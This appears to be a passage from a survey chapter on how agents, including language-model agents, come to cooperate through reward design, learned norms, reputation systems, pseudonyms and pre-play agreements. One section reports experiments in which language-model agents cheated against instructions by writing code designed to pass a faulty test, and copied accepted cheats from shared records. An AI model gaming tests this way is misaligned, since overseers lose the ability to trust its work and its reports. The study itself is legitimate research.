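In all these experiments each agent maximises its own reward. Designers can also obtain cooperation by changing the reward. Piche and colleagues trained some agents on the sum of both players' rewards, and pairs of them earned 49.9 each, almost the maximum. When paired with a greedy agent, they earned 17.5 and the greedy agent earned 50.6. Their training had rewarded them equally for their own points and their partner's, so they had no reason to favour their own. Their cooperation is therefore not evidence about whether a self-interested agent would learn to cooperate.

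An intrinsic reward can change an agent's incentives in ways that are easy to miss. In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) gave some agents an intrinsic reward equal to what each would earn by playing against a copy of itself. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, each unit increase in an agent's rate of cooperation lowers its actual payoff by 1 and raises this imagined payoff by 1. An agent that gives the imagined payoff more than half the weight should therefore cooperate even in a one-shot game, where keeping a promise to cooperate would otherwise always lower its payoff. The intrinsic reward did increase cooperation among agents that were unsure how far their interests aligned. Training on moral rewards changes the incentives in a similar way.

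Designers can also write cooperation into the learning algorithm. Clifton and Riché (2020), in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, proposed agents that maximise a measure of everyone's welfare and punish a partner they detect deviating from it. Advantage Alignment falls between designed and discovered cooperation. Its agents seek their own reward, and its update rule follows from assumptions about how the partner chooses its actions, but reciprocity is already visible in that rule. When Piche and colleagues set β to zero, every run ended in greedy play. The mixed-pool experiment is better evidence that agents can discover reciprocity, because it also worked with a standard learning rule and contained no term for the partner's reward.

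### Learning what a group punishes

Agents can easily recognise a defection in a two-player dilemma, but in a larger group they also have to learn which behaviour the others will punish. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built agents that learn this from a public record. Any agent can punish another within range by zapping it. Whenever an agent has the chance to zap another, all the agents learn what it saw and whether it fired. Each agent uses these records to train a classifier that predicts whether the group would disapprove of a given behaviour. Many earlier methods required agents to see one another's rewards, but these agents only need to see the sanctions.

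The researchers also built in a motivation to punish whatever the agents predict the group will disapprove of, but left the agents to learn which norm to enforce. If a few agents happen to punish the same behaviour early in training, others learn to predict the punishment and join in. In two games where agents could benefit from others' work without contributing, groups of these agents free-rode less and earned more per agent.

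Agents can also infer a norm without seeing anyone punished. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, designed agents that assume that everyone else follows a shared set of rules, and then use others' behaviour to work out what the rules are. Some rules are prohibitions, such as not taking apples from another agent's territory. Others are obligations, such as cleaning the river within 20 steps once pollution passes 30%. Each agent updates its belief in a set of rules N by Bayes' rule:

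P(N | actions) ∝ P(actions | N) × P(N)

Suppose an agent initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the group prohibits taking apples from foreign territory. It then sees another agent pass such an apple without taking it. If agents do this 90% of the time under the prohibition and 20% of the time without it, the observing agent's estimate rises to 19%. A second such observation raises it to 52%, and a third to 83%.

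The agent also subtracts an expected penalty for breaking rules from its reward. If an apple is worth 1 point and the penalty is 2, the agent should leave the apple alone once its belief in the rule passes 50%, which here takes two observations. It does so even if nobody else would punish it, but only because the designers built in that penalty. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan report that their agents needed orders of magnitude less experience than agents that learned norms from sanctions by trial and error. The norms also persisted as new agents replaced experienced ones.

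Both approaches can sustain norms that serve no purpose. Vinitsky and colleagues mention "silly rules", which neither help nor harm anyone directly. Their classifier predicts disapproval whether or not the behaviour does any damage. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents interpret one another's actions as if everyone already knew the rules. When one agent is only trying out a rule, others may therefore take its behaviour as evidence that the rule exists and adopt it. If the penalty for violations is high enough, any rule that the agents believe in strongly enough becomes stable. The fact that agents share a norm is therefore no evidence that it helps them cooperate.

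### Cheating that spreads between agents

Harmful practices can spread in a similar way. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 language-model agents. The agents solved programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code could not pass. They could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or, against their instructions, cheat by writing code designed to pass the test. The agents could read one another's work, but their underlying models did not change during the experiments, so any spread came from what they read and not from training.

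When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this increase to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. After seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The models differed widely, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

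One explanation is that agents took the acceptance of a cheat as permission to copy it. To test this, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. A line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. But agents may also have copied the cheat because it showed them how to pass the test. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated, so the example influenced many agents even when the record showed disapproval.

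Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours without labels showing whether it had been accepted or rejected. One planted agent in each network always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

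This cheating was not yet a lasting norm, since all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. In a different experiment, though, cheating carried over to a new problem with an empty record. The cheating rate on the new problem was 70% among agents that had been shown an accepted cheat on the first problem and 32% among those that had started with an empty record. The effect largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

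In the networks, warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds. But when the record marked a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the same cheat had no label.

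## Reputation, anonymity and disposable identities

An agent that breaks a promise to a stranger it will never meet again faces no retaliation from that stranger, but it may lose if other agents find out. Indirect reciprocity means treating a partner according to how that partner treated others. It can make cooperation worthwhile even when the same two agents rarely meet twice, as long as agents know who did what and have a rule for judging it.

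### Judging conduct towards others

The simplest rule is image scoring, which Nowak and Sigmund introduced in 1998. An agent's score rises when it helps and falls when it refuses, and other agents help only those with a high enough score. The same method works for promises if the score tracks whether an agent did what it said it would do.

Suppose an agent's score depends only on its last move, and helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the partner 2, as in the prisoner's dilemma used here. Ben refuses to help somebody for no good reason and then meets Ann. Under the rule, Ann should refuse him. But her score doesn't depend on whom she refused, so it turns bad. Carl then refuses Ann, and his score turns bad too.

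Ann knows that refusing to help Ben saves her 1 point now but loses her 2 points later if her next partner refuses her in return. She does better to help him if the chance of another round is above one half. But if everyone reasons this way, nobody punishes Ben, and he loses nothing by being selfish.

Standing, a rule that Robert Sugden described in 1986, avoids this by considering the partner as well as the move. Refusing an agent in bad standing doesn't harm one's own standing, while refusing an agent in good standing does. In 2004 Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa compared 4,096 combinations of a rule for judging others and a rule for acting on the judgments. Eight combinations, now called the leading eight, kept cooperation high and resisted invasion. They agree on these cases:

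| Conduct | Resulting standing |
|---|---|
| Helping a partner in good standing | Good |
| Refusing a partner in good standing | Bad |
| Refusing a partner in bad standing, by an agent in good standing | Good |

Under these rules Ann can punish Ben without losing her good standing, and Ben can recover his by helping someone in good standing. The eight rules differ in the reputation they assign to a good agent that helps a bad one, a bad agent that helps a bad one, and a bad agent that refuses to help a bad one. Each case has two possible verdicts, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules.

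These rules need more information than image scoring does. To judge whether Ann was right to refuse Ben, an observer must know Ben's standing at the time, which depends on whom Ben had refused and on that agent's standing in turn.

### How one mistake divides a group

The leading eight work well when everyone shares one record, but if agents keep their own records, a single misperception can set them against each other. Suppose Ann, Ben, Carl and Dana all follow the rules in the table and start in good standing. Ann helps Ben, but Dana mistakenly sees a refusal.

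| Round | What happens | Whom Dana thinks bad | Whom the others think bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann helps Ben, and Dana sees a refusal | Ann | Nobody |
| 2 | Dana refuses Ann | Ann | Dana |
| 3 | Ben refuses Dana | Ann, Ben | Dana |
| 4 | Carl refuses Dana | Ann, Ben, Carl | Dana |

Although every agent has followed the rules and only one observation was wrong, Dana thinks she is punishing Ann while the others see her refusing a good partner. When they punish her for it, she concludes that they have turned bad. After round 4 she could regain their good opinion by helping one of them, but she thinks they all deserve a refusal.

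A shared record would limit the damage even if it contained the same mistake. Everyone would consider Ann bad and accept Dana's refusal as justified, and Ann could restore her standing by helping her next partner. In simulations published in 2018, Hilbe and colleagues found that the leading eight strategies do badly when observers form private opinions and sometimes make mistakes.

Shared records depend on people being willing to report what happened. Friedman and Resnick (2001) mention in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback when a trade deserved it, apparently because users feared receiving it in return.

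### Language models with access to a record

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested whether language models make use of such records. They compared reputation with three other ways of supporting cooperation, in four dilemmas:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** The payoffs are the 3, 2, 1 and 0 used here.
- **Traveller's dilemma.** Two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both earn that number. Otherwise the player with the lower number earns 2 more than it, and the other earns 2 less than it. Both earn 5 if both name 5, but either could earn 6 by naming 4.
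- **Trust game.** One player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Both earn 10 if they cooperate and 4 if neither does. An investor whose partner keeps everything earns nothing.
- **Public goods game.** Each of three players can put a point into a pot. The pot grows by half and is then split equally, so a player gets back only half of each point it puts in.

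The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own total points and gave the actions neutral labels. The repeated games continued after each round with probability 0.8, and the models saw the last three rounds.

With repetition, a model kept the same partner. With reputation, it met a new partner each round and saw either that partner's record alone or one that also covered the partner's earlier partners. With mediation, a model could let a third party, the mediator, choose its move. A well-designed mediator cooperates if everyone delegates and defects if only some do, so refusing to delegate gains nothing.

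With contracts, the models could agree to transfer points depending on their moves. If a defector in the prisoner's dilemma must give a cooperator 2 points, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating becomes the better move whatever the partner does. The models proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

The table gives average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is what everyone earns if all defect and 1 is what everyone earns if all cooperate. The last column shows the average after 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics, which shifted an evenly mixed population towards the models that earned more.

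| Mechanism | Average across models | After replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | Not available |
| Reputation, longer record | 0.23 | Not available |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, selection removed the little cooperation there was. GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of the games, and the other models earned more at its expense. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection favored cooperation because models that failed to cooperate earned less. The effect of selection could not be calculated for the reputation games because the calculation needs a payoff for each pairing of models, and partners kept changing.

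Reputation did much better in some games than in others. When models saw only the partner's own record, the average was 0.67 in the trust game, 0.41 in the prisoner's dilemma, 0.17 in the public goods game and 0.04 in the traveller's dilemma.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under every mechanism if the chance of another round is high enough. Under reputation, the strongest version of the proof uses players' standing, which can't be worked out from three rounds of history and needs the full longer record. Three rounds still allow a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which players may threaten punishments that they would not want to carry out.

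The models' choices also suggest that they made little use of reputation. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record yet. They defected 80 to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected. An AI judge found no mention of reciprocity in their stated reasons in the reputation games, but found some in the games with a fixed partner.

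Models also did no better when the game was expected to last longer. When they saw the partner's own record in the prisoner's dilemma, they averaged 1.54 points per round with a continuation probability of 0.7, 1.41 with 0.8 and 1.32 with 0.9. An agent that cooperated to protect its future points should have become more cooperative as that probability rose.

### A reputation system that worked better

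Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, report a much better result with RepuNet, a reputation system they built for groups of 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. In a prisoner's dilemma, agents with RepuNet cooperated 93% of the time over the last five rounds, compared with 9% without it. In a game about joining a voluntary energy-saving programme, 85% took part with RepuNet and 19% without it. In an investment game, the figures were 98% and 17%.

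RepuNet gives agents more than a list of past moves. After each meeting, an agent assesses its partner in writing, with a score from −1 to 1, and also writes an assessment of its own reputation. It can then gossip about the partner and decides whether to stay connected to it. Cooperative agents formed clusters and cut off defectors, so an agent that defected could lose future partners as well as points. In CoopEval, by contrast, agents were paired at random and could not refuse to play.

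The instructions also differed. Ren and colleagues gave some agents a preference for the group's welfare and others a preference for their own gain, while CoopEval told every model to maximise its own points. Those preferences probably don't explain the gap between 93% and 9%, since agents without RepuNet also had assigned preferences. But they make it harder to conclude that purely self-interested agents would cooperate under the same system.

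When the researchers removed gossip from RepuNet, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell only from 93% to 90%. When they kept gossip but removed the stored reputations, it fell to 46%, with large differences between runs. The stored reputations therefore mattered more than the gossip. In the energy-saving game, about 90% of the gossip was positive. The researchers did not test the effect of stored reputations separately from the choice of partners, so the experiment does not show whether RepuNet would work with randomly assigned partners.

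### Punishment that spreads through an anonymous population

Both systems let agents recognise their partners. Michihiro Kandori (1992) and Glenn Ellison (1994) showed that cooperation can be an equilibrium even when players meet at random, cannot tell one another apart, and know only what has happened to them. Each player cooperates until a partner defects against it, and then defects against everyone. A single defection therefore spreads through the population until it reaches the player that started it.

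In one example, four players form new pairs at random each round. Ann defects against Ben and earns 3. In the next round, she has a one-in-three chance of meeting Ben again and earning 1. Otherwise she meets a player who is still cooperating and earns another 3, while Ben defects against the fourth player, and everyone defects from then on.

At a continuation probability of 0.8, Ann can expect about 8.5 points in total from this breach, compared with 10 from cooperating throughout. The breach earns her less than cooperating whenever the probability is above about 0.69. With a fixed partner the threshold was 0.5, because the punishment began in the next round.

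In a large population, the punishment can come too late to deter defection. The number of defectors can at most double each round, so among 1,000 players it takes at least nine rounds before half of them are defecting. Until then, Ann earns on average at least as much as she would by cooperating. The chance that the game continues long enough for her to start losing is 0.8⁹, or about 13%, so she does better to defect.

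Players who meet a defector must also have an incentive to spread the punishment by defecting against others. Such a player could instead keep cooperating to slow the collapse of cooperation, since the collapse will eventually reduce its own payoff too. Kandori's proof required the loss from cooperating with a defector to be large enough to rule this out, while Ellison extended the result to other payoffs.

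Mistakes are a bigger problem. If each of 1,000 players defects by accident 1% of the time, about ten do so every round. A temporary punishment, which Ellison also considered, allows cooperation to recover if mistakes are rare enough. But as Friedman and Resnick point out, in a large enough population somebody makes a mistake almost every round, so the punishment hardly ever ends.

### Starting again under a new name

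Online, people often recognise each other by names that are easy to replace. An agent with a bad record can drop its identity and return under a new one, which is called whitewashing. Friedman and Resnick give the example of a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. After the members found out, she moved to other groups with new stories.

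If names were permanent, players could cooperate with newcomers and punish anyone who had misbehaved in the previous round. When players can change their names at will, the same policy lets a cheat return as a newcomer and receive cooperation again. To prevent this, the other players have to treat newcomers badly enough that nobody wants to start again under a new name.

Friedman and Resnick model a large population in which a fixed share of players leaves each round and new ones replace them. Their payoffs are one point lower than those used here, which doesn't change the incentives. Under a convention they call "paying your dues", a newcomer cooperates with an established player, who sometimes defects. A public random signal determines when the established player may defect.

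Suppose 10% of players leave each round, so that a player stays for ten rounds on average. Ignoring mistakes, established players need to defect against newcomers about 58% of the time. The figures work out as follows:

- A newcomer meets an established player 90% of the time. It earns 2 − 0.9 × 0.58 × 2, or about 0.95, in its first round.
- An established player meets a newcomer 10% of the time. It earns 2 + 0.1 × 0.58, or about 2.06.
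- A player that cheats another established player gains 1 point. It then has a 90% chance of remaining in the game, where it must start again as a newcomer and lose about 1.11 points. The expected loss, 0.9 × 1.11, just cancels the gain.

The loss to the whole population is small here, with players averaging 1.95 points per round instead of 2. It grows as players leave more often, and the average would be 1.89 if 20% left each round. Newcomers bear the loss even though most of them have done nothing wrong.

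The players could make newcomers pay dues only if an established player had misbehaved in the previous round. This would spare nearly all newcomers in a population that never made mistakes. But with many players and occasional mistakes, somebody would misbehave almost every round. Friedman and Resnick prove that when the population is large and mistakes are rare but unavoidable, no equilibrium in their model does substantially better than making every newcomer pay dues.

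Similar customs exist outside the model. Sellers on eBay might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but send goods to an established buyer at once. When people traded cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation had to send first. These customs resemble exploitation, because established players profit from newcomers who cannot refuse, but they also keep established players honest with one another.

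### Whitewashers in a population

Feldman and Chuang, in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied the same problem with replicator dynamics. A whitewasher always defects and changes its name after every interaction. Tit-for-tat cooperates with every stranger, so a whitewasher earns 3 points each round against it, while two tit-for-tat players earn 2 each. Whitewashers therefore take over the population.

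Charging a fee for new names can prevent this. With the payoffs used here and a continuation probability of 0.8, tit-for-tat resists whitewashers if the fee is more than 1.25 points. If the fee exceeds 2 points, a defector does better by keeping its old name and accepting the punishment.

Feldman and Chuang also tested image scoring. Their discriminators help partners with good scores and help strangers with some probability, while whitewashers are always strangers. If half of each group starts with a good score, the discriminators can win only if they help strangers less than half the time, and the limit can be lower. Suppose helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the partner 2, the continuation probability is 0.8, and discriminators know one another's scores 90% of the time. By the paper's formula, discriminators can then resist a small number of whitewashers only if they help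 strangers less than about 21% of the time. If whitewashers make up half the population, the limit is about 7%.

This distrust continues to reduce payoffs after the whitewashers have gone. Discriminators still refuse to help other discriminators whose scores they don't know, and each refusal lowers the refuser's score. If they help strangers 21% of the time, the average payoff in a long game settles at 21% of what full cooperation would give. A different rule for judging refusals might reduce this loss, since image scoring lowers an agent's score even when it refuses for a good reason.

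The limit of one half depends on the starting scores. Whitewashers always win if everyone begins with a bad score, but if everyone begins with a good score, discriminators can sometimes win even when they help strangers more than half the time.

### What happens when groups become anonymous

Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared groups of identifiable players with groups of anonymous ones in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*. They used Clean Up, a video game in which five players collect apples from an orchard. The apples grow only if somebody keeps a nearby river clean. Players can't clean and pick apples at the same time, so each does best if the others clean.

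In all, 120 people completed the experiment, and each group played seven episodes in each condition. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked alike, and participants saw only their own bar. Participants earned half a penny per point, up to a limit.

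Groups cleaned more and collected more points when players were identifiable (F ratios of 199.4 for cleaning and 89.4 for points). An F ratio compares the difference between conditions with the variation within them, so values this large are strong evidence of an effect but don't measure its size. Groups with identifiable players also took turns at the river more often, and groups that took turns more often tended to earn more points.

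The experiment changed two things at once by giving identifiable players both distinct colours and visible records. Players could also fine one another, and each fine took 4 points from the player who imposed it and 40 from the player who received it. Distinct colours let a group direct its fines at those who never cleaned, so the improvement may have come partly from fear of punishment. Hughes and colleagues do not claim that reputation must explain it.

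The researchers then trained 120 reinforcement learners for each condition and found the same pattern. Identifiable agents cleaned more (F = 1,090.7), earned more (F = 2,030.3) and took turns more often. But these agents had an extra reward for reputation:

extra reward = −α × (shortfall below the group average) − β × (excess above the group average)

Here α was between 2.4 and 3.0 and β between 0.16 and 0.20, so an agent whose recent cleaning fell 10 units below the group average lost about 27 points of reward, while one that exceeded it by 10 lost about 2. In the anonymous condition, the researchers added heavy noise to the information about who had cleaned.

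The learners therefore had a reason to clean even if nobody treated them differently for not cleaning. Their behaviour shows that a built-in concern for reputation can reproduce what people did, but not that agents interested only in apples would learn to care about reputation. According to Hughes and colleagues, most learning algorithms do not cooperate in Clean Up at all.

### Language models told that nobody is watching

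Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested anonymity more directly in *SODE*, where five small open language models played a one-round prisoner's dilemma. In half of the trials, the researchers told the model that future opponents would see its choice, and in the other half that its choice was anonymous and would leave no record.

Three models trained to reason before answering cooperated about 12 percentage points more often when the choice was public. For two models without this training, the difference was about 4 points. The partner's reputation had a much larger effect. The reasoning models cooperated 53 points more often with partners with high reputation scores than with those with low scores, and the other models did so 37 points more often.

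No later round followed, so these models could not gain anything from a good record. Publicity affected their behavior only through the wording of the prompt. In private, the reasoning models also sometimes defected more against partners with the highest possible score than against partners just below it. Jung and colleagues suggest that the models were exploiting partners they expected to cooperate.

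The researchers also set up societies of five anonymous agents. In each episode, every pair played ten rounds. Agents could see the moves in their current match and anonymous records of past matches, but could not link a partner to its earlier behavior. In some societies, the researchers instructed two of the five agents to keep cooperating and forgive defections.

Adding these two cooperators raised cooperation among the other agents by about 9 percentage points in the reasoning models and lowered it by about 10 points in the others. The effect ranged from a rise of 14 points for Qwen3-8B to a fall of 12 points for Llama-3.1-8B. In all five models, the instructed cooperators also cooperated less often in these mixed societies than when everyone in the society had the same instructions.

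All these societies were anonymous, so they cannot show how much anonymity reduced cooperation. They do show that a few generous agents won't reliably make an anonymous group more cooperative. Some models responded to generosity by cooperating more, while others cooperated less with the agents most willing to forgive them.

### Identifiers that agents cannot replace

If reputations fail because agents can change their names, an obvious remedy is to make names harder to replace. Charging a fee for each new name does this, but it may exclude people who would have cooperated. Friedman and Resnick consider a population in which money is worth a hundred times as much to poor players as to wealthy ones. If players stay for ten rounds on average, a fee large enough to stop a wealthy player from cheating and then buying a new name costs a poor player the equivalent of about 111 points. Ten rounds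 of cooperation are worth only 10 points more than ten rounds of defection, so poor players would stay away.

Requiring real names would avoid the fee but expose people with good reasons to hide their identities, such as whistleblowers or members of a support group for people with AIDS. Friedman and Resnick propose a compromise, the once-in-a-lifetime identifier. A trusted intermediary gives each person one pseudonym that cannot be replaced for each social arena, such as a group of related forums. Everyone in that arena can see the pseudonym's record without learning whose it is.

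A blind signature can keep the pseudonym secret from the intermediary as well. It works like a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. A person puts a new pseudonym inside and signs the outside with their real name. The intermediary checks that this person hasn't applied before, then signs the sealed envelope, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the pseudonym inside.

People still lose some privacy. The intermediary could link a person to a new pseudonym by comparing the time of the request with the pseudonym's first appearance, so people would need to wait before using theirs. Everything a person does in one arena also stays on the same record, and someone with an undeserved bad reputation cannot start again. Ordinary pseudonyms would remain available, but few people could realistically use one because in the proposed equilibrium everyone defects against anyone who does.

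AI agents also make whitewashing easier because one person or company can run many copies. If each copy can get its own identifier, the operator can discard those with bad records and start new ones. To prevent this, a limit on identifiers would have to apply to each operator. Chan and colleagues' 2025 proposals for AI agent infrastructure include ways to link an agent's actions to its user. If that link were public, it would also reveal what the user's agents had been doing. Giving each user a separate pseudonym in each arena would hide the user's name, but others could still connect all of that user's agents' activities there.

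## Agreements made before play, with and without enforcement

Retaliation and reputation deter broken promises by making an agent worse off in later games, so they only work if the agent will play again. Two strangers who will meet only once can instead agree in advance on a penalty for breaking a promise. Han, Pereira and colleagues used evolutionary models in *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (2013) to work out when such agreements make cooperation advantageous in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

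### Paying for a deal

In their model, a player can propose before the game that both players cooperate. The proposer pays an arrangement cost, a, to make the offer credible. A partner that accepts and then defects owes the proposer compensation, k. If the partner turns the deal down, the two don't play. The population contains five strategies:

- **Proposers** offer the deal, pay for it and cooperate if the partner accepts.
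- **Unconditional cooperators** accept any deal and always cooperate, but never propose.
- **Defectors** refuse every deal and defect whenever they play.
- **Fake committers** accept the deal and then defect.
- **Free-riders** cooperate if somebody else pays to arrange a deal, and otherwise defect.

The table shows what happens when a proposer meets each type, using the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. If the two don't play, each earns 1, the same as for mutual defection. When two proposers meet, only one pays the cost, so each pays half of it on average.

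| Partner | Proposer earns | Partner earns |
|---|---|---|
| Another proposer | 2 − a/2 | 2 − a/2 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 2 − a | 2 |
| Defector | 1 | 1 |
| Fake committer | k − a | 3 − k |
| Free-rider | 2 − a | 2 |

Defectors, fake committers and free-riders earn 1 against one another, because none of them proposes a deal and all of them defect without one.

Han and colleagues asked when proposers would earn more than a rival strategy in a population split equally between the two. In a large population, the strategy that earns more at an equal split is more likely to replace its rival than to be replaced by it.

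Take fake committers first. Proposers average half of (2 − a/2) + (k − a), and fake committers average half of (3 − k) + 1. Proposers therefore do better if

k > 1 + 3a/4

If the arrangement cost is 0.4, compensation has to exceed 1.3 points for proposers to do better than fake committers. With compensation of 1 point, fake committers would average 1.5 and proposers 1.2. With 2 points, fake committers would average 1 and proposers 1.7. One point cancels what a fake committer gains by breaking its promise, but proposers also have to recover the arrangement cost, which fake committers never bear.

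Compensation does not deter free-riders, because they keep every agreement they enter but leave others to pay the cost of arranging it. When two free-riders meet, both defect, because neither will pay to arrange an agreement. In an equal mix of free-riders and proposers, free-riders earn an average of 1.5 and proposers earn 2 − 3a/4, where a is the cost of arranging an agreement, so proposers do better only if a is below 2/3.

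In simulations with 100 players, an arrangement cost of 0.25 and compensation of 4, the population consisted of proposers most of the time. Unconditional cooperators can replace proposers because they benefit from agreements without paying to arrange them. Defectors then exploit the unconditional cooperators until proposers return. Raising the compensation well above its threshold made little further difference, but free-riders took over when the arrangement cost exceeded its limit.

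Proposers can deal with free-riders by asking their partners to pay half the cost and refusing to play with anyone who won't. The limit on the arrangement cost then rises from 2/3 to 2, and compensation only has to exceed 1 + a/4.

This assumes that proposers can collect what fake committers owe them. If proposers can collect only half the time, the agreed compensation has to be twice as large. At an arrangement cost of 0.4, for example, it would have to exceed 2.6 points instead of 1.3.

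### Agreements compared with plain punishment

Players could also skip the agreement and give up points to punish anyone who defects against them. Han and colleagues compared the two approaches when arranging a deal or punishing a defector took about 0.05 points from the player who did it. To produce as much cooperation as the agreements did, punishers had to take about 14 points from each defector, in a game where defecting against a cooperator gains only 1 point. Agreements may have worked better partly because proposers could refuse to play with anyone who rejected a deal.

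Punishment worked better than agreements when agreements were costly. Costly agreements favour free-riders, who owe no compensation, whereas a punisher needs no agreement to punish them for defecting. But punishers can also punish cooperators, as some people do in experiments, while under an agreement only players who have accepted the terms can owe compensation.

The points lost in arranging an agreement are spread over all the rounds it lasts. At a continuation probability of 0.8, a game lasts five rounds on average, so a loss of 2 points comes to 0.4 per round. In the repeated games studied in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, the most successful players proposed agreements and kept them except by mistake. If a partner broke the agreement, these players defected for the rest of the game, much as grim trigger does.

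### Getting players to join

An institution could enforce agreements instead of leaving each proposer to claim compensation. But penalties for breaking agreements can't be applied to players who never join one. In *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation*, Han (2021) examined how an institution should divide its budget between getting players to join and getting them to comply.

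In this model, an agreement exists only if both players accept it, and they share its cost. Each strategy specifies whether to accept an agreement, whether to cooperate if there is one, and whether to cooperate if there isn't, which gives eight strategies. Han was most interested in compliers, who accept agreements, cooperate when one exists and defect otherwise.

Two compliers earn 2 − a/2 each, where a is the arrangement cost, while players who refuse to join and always defect earn 1. In an equal mix, compliers do better than these refusers if a is below 2. Fining those who break agreements does not change that limit, since refusers have no agreement to break. If the institution instead gives u points to everyone who keeps an agreement, the limit rises to 2 + 2u, so a reward of 2 points raises it to 6.

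In the simulations, rewards produced more cooperation than penalties unless the budget and the arrangement cost were both small. Spending part of the budget on players willing to join an agreement often raised cooperation further, especially when the rest went on penalties. This part had to be larger when joining cost more. But if the institution spent too much on getting players to join, it had too little left to secure compliance, and players who joined and then defected came to dominate.

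The case for rewards is weaker than these results suggest. Compliance required a reward of at least about 1 point per player, which is as much as each player gains from mutual cooperation in this game. A reward also has to go to everyone who complies, whereas a penalty that deters breaches rarely has to be imposed. Han assumed that a point used for a reward affects the recipient as much as a point used for a penalty, and acknowledged that rewards might require more points once compliance was common.

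Occasional mistakes about whether to join an agreement helped compliers. Without such mistakes, every pair in a population of compliers has an agreement, so players who would cooperate even without one earn just as much as compliers and can spread by chance. Defectors who refuse to join can then exploit these unconditional cooperators. Mistakes leave some pairs without an agreement, and in those pairs a complier earns more than an unconditional cooperator.

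Ogbo, Song and Han (2025), in *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, applied the same budget question to two firms that do best by adopting different technologies. Rewards again worked better than penalties. But in one version of the game, coordination fell steadily towards zero as more of the reward budget went to paying firms to join, so paying agents to join may not help.

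Agreements in such games are also a weaker test of promise keeping. Ogbo, Elgarig and Han (2020) point out in *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* that a firm that breaks its agreement does not earn the temptation payoff that makes faking attractive in a prisoner's dilemma.

Penalising only those who join an agreement can still have advantages. In a model that Han describes, companies race to develop AI and can move faster by skipping safety precautions. Penalising every company that skipped them also reduced innovation that would have been beneficial overall. Penalising only companies that had voluntarily pledged to take precautions reduced unsafe conduct without this side effect.

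### Promises without compensation

Players in these models can break a promise, but somebody has to make them pay for it. Krellner and Han (2025), in *Words are not Wind*, removed the compensation and relied on reputation instead. In their game, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives its partner b points. When b is 2, the incentives are the same as with the payoffs used here. Each round has three steps:

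1. **Commit.** Two randomly chosen players each decide whether to offer a promise to cooperate. If both offer, they have an arrangement, everyone learns of it, and each pays the arrangement cost, a. An offer from only one of them has no effect.
2. **Act.** Each player cooperates or defects.
3. **Judge.** If there was an arrangement, observers form a good opinion of a player that cooperated and a bad opinion of one that defected. If there was none, they keep the opinions they had.

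Every player observes every round and keeps its own opinions. Observers occasionally mistake cooperation for defection or the reverse. Three rules for committing and three for cooperating give nine strategies:

| | Never cooperates | Cooperates in an arrangement | Always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Never commits** | Defector | Defector in practice | Unconditional cooperator |
| **Commits if it trusts the partner** | Observant faker | Observant upholder | Observant cooperator |
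| **Always commits** | Naive faker | Naive upholder | Naive cooperator |

The average payoff of player i against player j is

b × xⱼ − xᵢ − a × wᵢ × wⱼ

where x is a player's probability of cooperating and w its probability of offering to commit. An arrangement needs both offers, so its probability is wᵢ × wⱼ. For a naive player w is 1, and for an observant player it equals the partner's reputation, meaning the share of players with a good opinion of the partner. An upholder cooperates only in arrangements, so its x is also wᵢ × wⱼ.

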